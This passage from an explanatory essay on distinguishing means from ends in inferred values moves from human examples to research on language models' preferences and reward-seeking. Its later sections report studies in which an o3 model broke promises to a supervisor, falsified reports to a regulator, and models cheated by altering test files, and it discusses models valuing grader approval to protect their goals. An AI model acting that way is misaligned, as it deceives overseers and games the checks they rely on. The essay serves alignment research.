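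Suppose Alice chooses between two one-step clips that begin in the same place, one ending with her eating vegetables and the other with her eating ice cream. The shared beginning cancels out, so her choice depends only on the values of the endings, which are 5 for vegetables and 3 for ice cream. The program treats these values as rewards. If Alice eats for health, it will assign a reward to the vegetables themselves, although their true reward is 0. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value from them.

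### A scale with no "because"

The way researchers represent people's values can also hide the difference between means and ends. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she values it. It can show that she prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, and being free of flu to having it, but not that she wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. A program that infers her values from her behavior might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no grounds for inferring that she wants to avoid flu, or that she might like to know which of her colleagues are ill.

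De Font-Reaulx's remedy is to represent her values as a network, with arrows for what she thinks causes what. The value of an outcome *o* is then

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects

Here r(*o*) is what *o* is worth in itself. Impact is the expected worth of *x* if *o* happens, minus its expected worth if *o* doesn't happen. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and avoiding it 0, that the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.3 to 0.1, and that she mildly dislikes injections (−0.5):

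- expected worth with the vaccine: 0.1 × −10 = −1
- expected worth without it: 0.3 × −10 = −3
- impact of the vaccine: −1 − (−3) = 2
- total value of the vaccine: −0.5 + 2 = 1.5

If Miriam were immune without the vaccine, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to put up with the injection. This is the train-ticket sum, *p* × *E* + *r*, except that *p* is now the difference the means makes to the chance of the end. The full version counts only the vaccine's effects. Vaccinated people may be more careful than others, for example, but an injection wouldn't make Miriam careful.

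De Font-Reaulx wants to use the network mainly to predict values that people have never had a chance to show. We have never seen Emmanuel Macron's cousin near a scorpion, but we can be confident that he doesn't want one in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Spotify can predict which songs somebody will like from the habits of similar listeners, but no such records exist for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. If most preferences are derived, a program given a person's ends and beliefs can infer many of their other preferences.

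A program can use the network to record the difference between means and ends, but it still has to work out which is which. Alice's choice fits both a network in which vegetables are worth 5 in themselves and one in which they are worth 0 but lead to health. De Font-Reaulx can infer from Miriam's vaccination that she dislikes flu only by assuming that being vaccinated has no worth to her in itself. That assumption is safe for injections but not for vegetables, which Alice may value in themselves.

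Acquired ends would also make the predictions less accurate. Someone who knew everything a miser wanted to buy, and how likely he was to buy it, would still underestimate how much he wanted money.

### Changing the lunch

An observer can separate the explanations by changing what leads to what, changing the worth of the end, or offering the end by another route. The table shows what each of the three women would choose, with the total for vegetables first and the total for ice cream second:

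| Situation | Eats for health | Likes the taste | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lunch | Vegetables (5, 3) | Vegetables (5, 3) | Vegetables (5, 3) |
| She learns that vegetables don't improve her health | Ice cream (0, 3) | Vegetables (5, 3) | Ice cream (2, 3) |
| She stops caring about health | Ice cream (0, 3) | Vegetables (5, 3) | Ice cream (2, 3) |
| The ice cream is now just as healthy | Ice cream (5, 8) | Vegetables (5, 3) | Ice cream (5, 6) |

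The second row corresponds to the commuter's rail strike, and the third to the closed office and to devaluation in animals. The third test is hardly practical when the goal is health, because it is hard to make a person stop caring about her health. The last test is the easiest to run because it only requires Alice to believe the menu's description of the ice cream, not to give up a goal or a belief about vegetables.

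The woman with both motives makes the same choices as the woman who eats only for health. An observer would need a less tempting alternative to detect her liking for vegetables. Suppose each woman has learned that vegetables do nothing for her health, and can choose between them and a dry cracker worth 1. The woman with both motives would take the vegetables (2 against 1), while the woman who ate them only for health would take the cracker (0 against 1).

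Each test also removes only the end the observer has thought of. A woman who ate vegetables to please her mother might choose them in every row, and so might someone who ordered them out of habit. An observer could easily conclude that both enjoyed the taste. Even if Alice does enjoy the taste, her present choices don't show whether she always did or came to like vegetables because they kept her healthy.

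### Do language models rank means by where they lead?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a means-end structure in language models' stated preferences. They repeatedly asked each model which of two described situations it would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any tendency to answer "A" or "B". They then assigned the situations the utilities that best predicted the model's answers.

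One test for instrumental values uses 20 small scenarios. Each has two starting states and two final states, with a given probability of getting from each starting state to each final state. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, the utility it assigns to each one should be the average of the final states' utilities, weighted by the probability of reaching them from that starting state.

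Suppose that working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion and coasting gives 20%, and that a model's utilities are 2 for promotion and −1 for no promotion. The starting states should then have these utilities:

- working hard: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1
- coasting: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4

If the model's answers instead gave working hard a utility of 1.6, the extra 0.5 would be like the residue *r*. Mazeika and colleagues fitted rewards on the final states to all four utilities and measured the remaining error. The error fell substantially as models became larger and more capable.

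A flexible enough calculation can fit almost anything, so they repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, such as working hard now making promotion less likely. The fit was much worse. If the two probabilities in the example above were swapped, the calculation would give −0.4 for working hard and 1.1 for coasting, the reverse of the model's utilities. Changing the rewards couldn't fix this, because rewards that matched the model's utilities for the starting states would no longer match its utility for the promotion itself.

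These results are good evidence that the larger models' stated preferences are arranged like means and ends, but they don't show how the preferences formed. A model might work out that hard work leads to promotion and value hard work for that reason. Or it might have picked up both rankings separately from human writing, in which people tend to speak well of both. The resulting utilities could fit a means-and-ends pattern equally well, because the people who wrote the text already valued hard work for the sake of promotion.

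The control doesn't settle this either. The unrealistic probabilities probably entered only the researchers' calculation, so the models never had to respond to a change in which actions led to which outcomes. A test closer to the second row of Alice's table would be to tell a model that one firm promotes people by lottery, then ask how it ranks working hard there. A model that had only learned to rate hard work highly might not lower its ranking.

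Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues partly checked this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This test compared the models' answers with other answers, not with actions that have consequences. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for the far more capable ones that followed.

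### Setting the grader against the developer

A more direct test is to change what a model believes and observe what it does. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, using scores from an automated grader that might, for example, check whether code passes its tests. A model that scores well could be aiming at what its developers want or at whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two aims produce the same behaviour, just as taste and health did at Alice's ordinary lunch.

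Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party liked but not how any AI behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

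The measure is the difference between the two copies. If a model writes code in double quotes 80% of the time when it believes the grader prefers them, and 30% of the time when it believes the leadership does, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. (For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% didn't hide a difference.)

The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences because an early version with only one party had failed. A model that learned what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too, and follow the grader's preferences to please the users. One model trained to please the leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, so it adopted the style.

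Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, its results slightly favoured the grader over users even for the model trained to please users. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

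They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

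The most striking results involve honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise and fail or break it and finish the job. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
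| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to how often the late version had broken its promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it much more dishonest. Its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, after which it nearly always kept its word. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

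The researchers also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tests by altering the test files. For one coding style on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the model it was based on. For the other model it was 15 points, compared with 2.

### An end, or one more means?

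These experiments change what leads to approval, as in the second row of Alice's table. They show that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, but not that it wanted the grader's approval as an end. A model might instead want approval because a bad score could lead its developers to change some other goal it has. Either kind of model would follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish the two.

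To separate these cases, researchers would have to make approval useless to the model. They could use the same kind of documents to convince it that a grader still scores its work but nobody uses the scores for training or anything else. If the model wanted approval only as protection, it should then stop following the grader. If the model kept doing so, it might value approval as an end, although a trained habit of consulting the grader could produce the same behavior.

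The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change comes from a single run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the set-up didn't suit it. They had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

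### Why varied training may favour general strategies

If reinforcement learning does make models seek reward, one explanation is that working out what the grader will reward helps in almost every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of test helps only with that test.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for questions of this kind in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

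A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes it easier to see why. With each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

(how often the model does it) × (how much better than average it scores)

Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the model uses in 10% of its attempts there. It also tries to work out what the grader wants in 2% of its attempts everywhere. Both do equally well when the model uses them, with an advantage of 1. If training divides a fixed number of batches equally among the environments, each trick gains weight only in its own share of them. The average gains per batch at the start of training are:

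| Number of environments | Each trick | Working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The trick gains weight five times as fast as the general strategy when there is one environment, but with twenty, the general strategy gains weight four times as fast as any trick. These differences then grow because a behaviour gains weight faster as it becomes more common.

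In this example, a general strategy that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as many environments to keep up. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides some evidence for the underlying formula. Across 318 training runs, it compared the actual gains in reward with predictions based on each model before reinforcement learning, using a constant fitted to just one run. It found that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage together predicted its later course better than frequency alone. That supports the general picture of selection but doesn't test whether variety produces reward-seeking.

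The argument resembles Rigoli's conjecture that money becomes more valuable to someone who uses it in many places. But a strategy can spread through training without anything becoming an end, since the formula includes only the model's actions and its scores.

The same arithmetic also favours trying to do what the developers want, which is just as general a strategy wherever the grader rewards it. More variety would therefore help both strategies against narrow tricks without favouring either over the other. Training can favour one only where the two lead to different behaviour, and there it favours whichever the grader scores higher.
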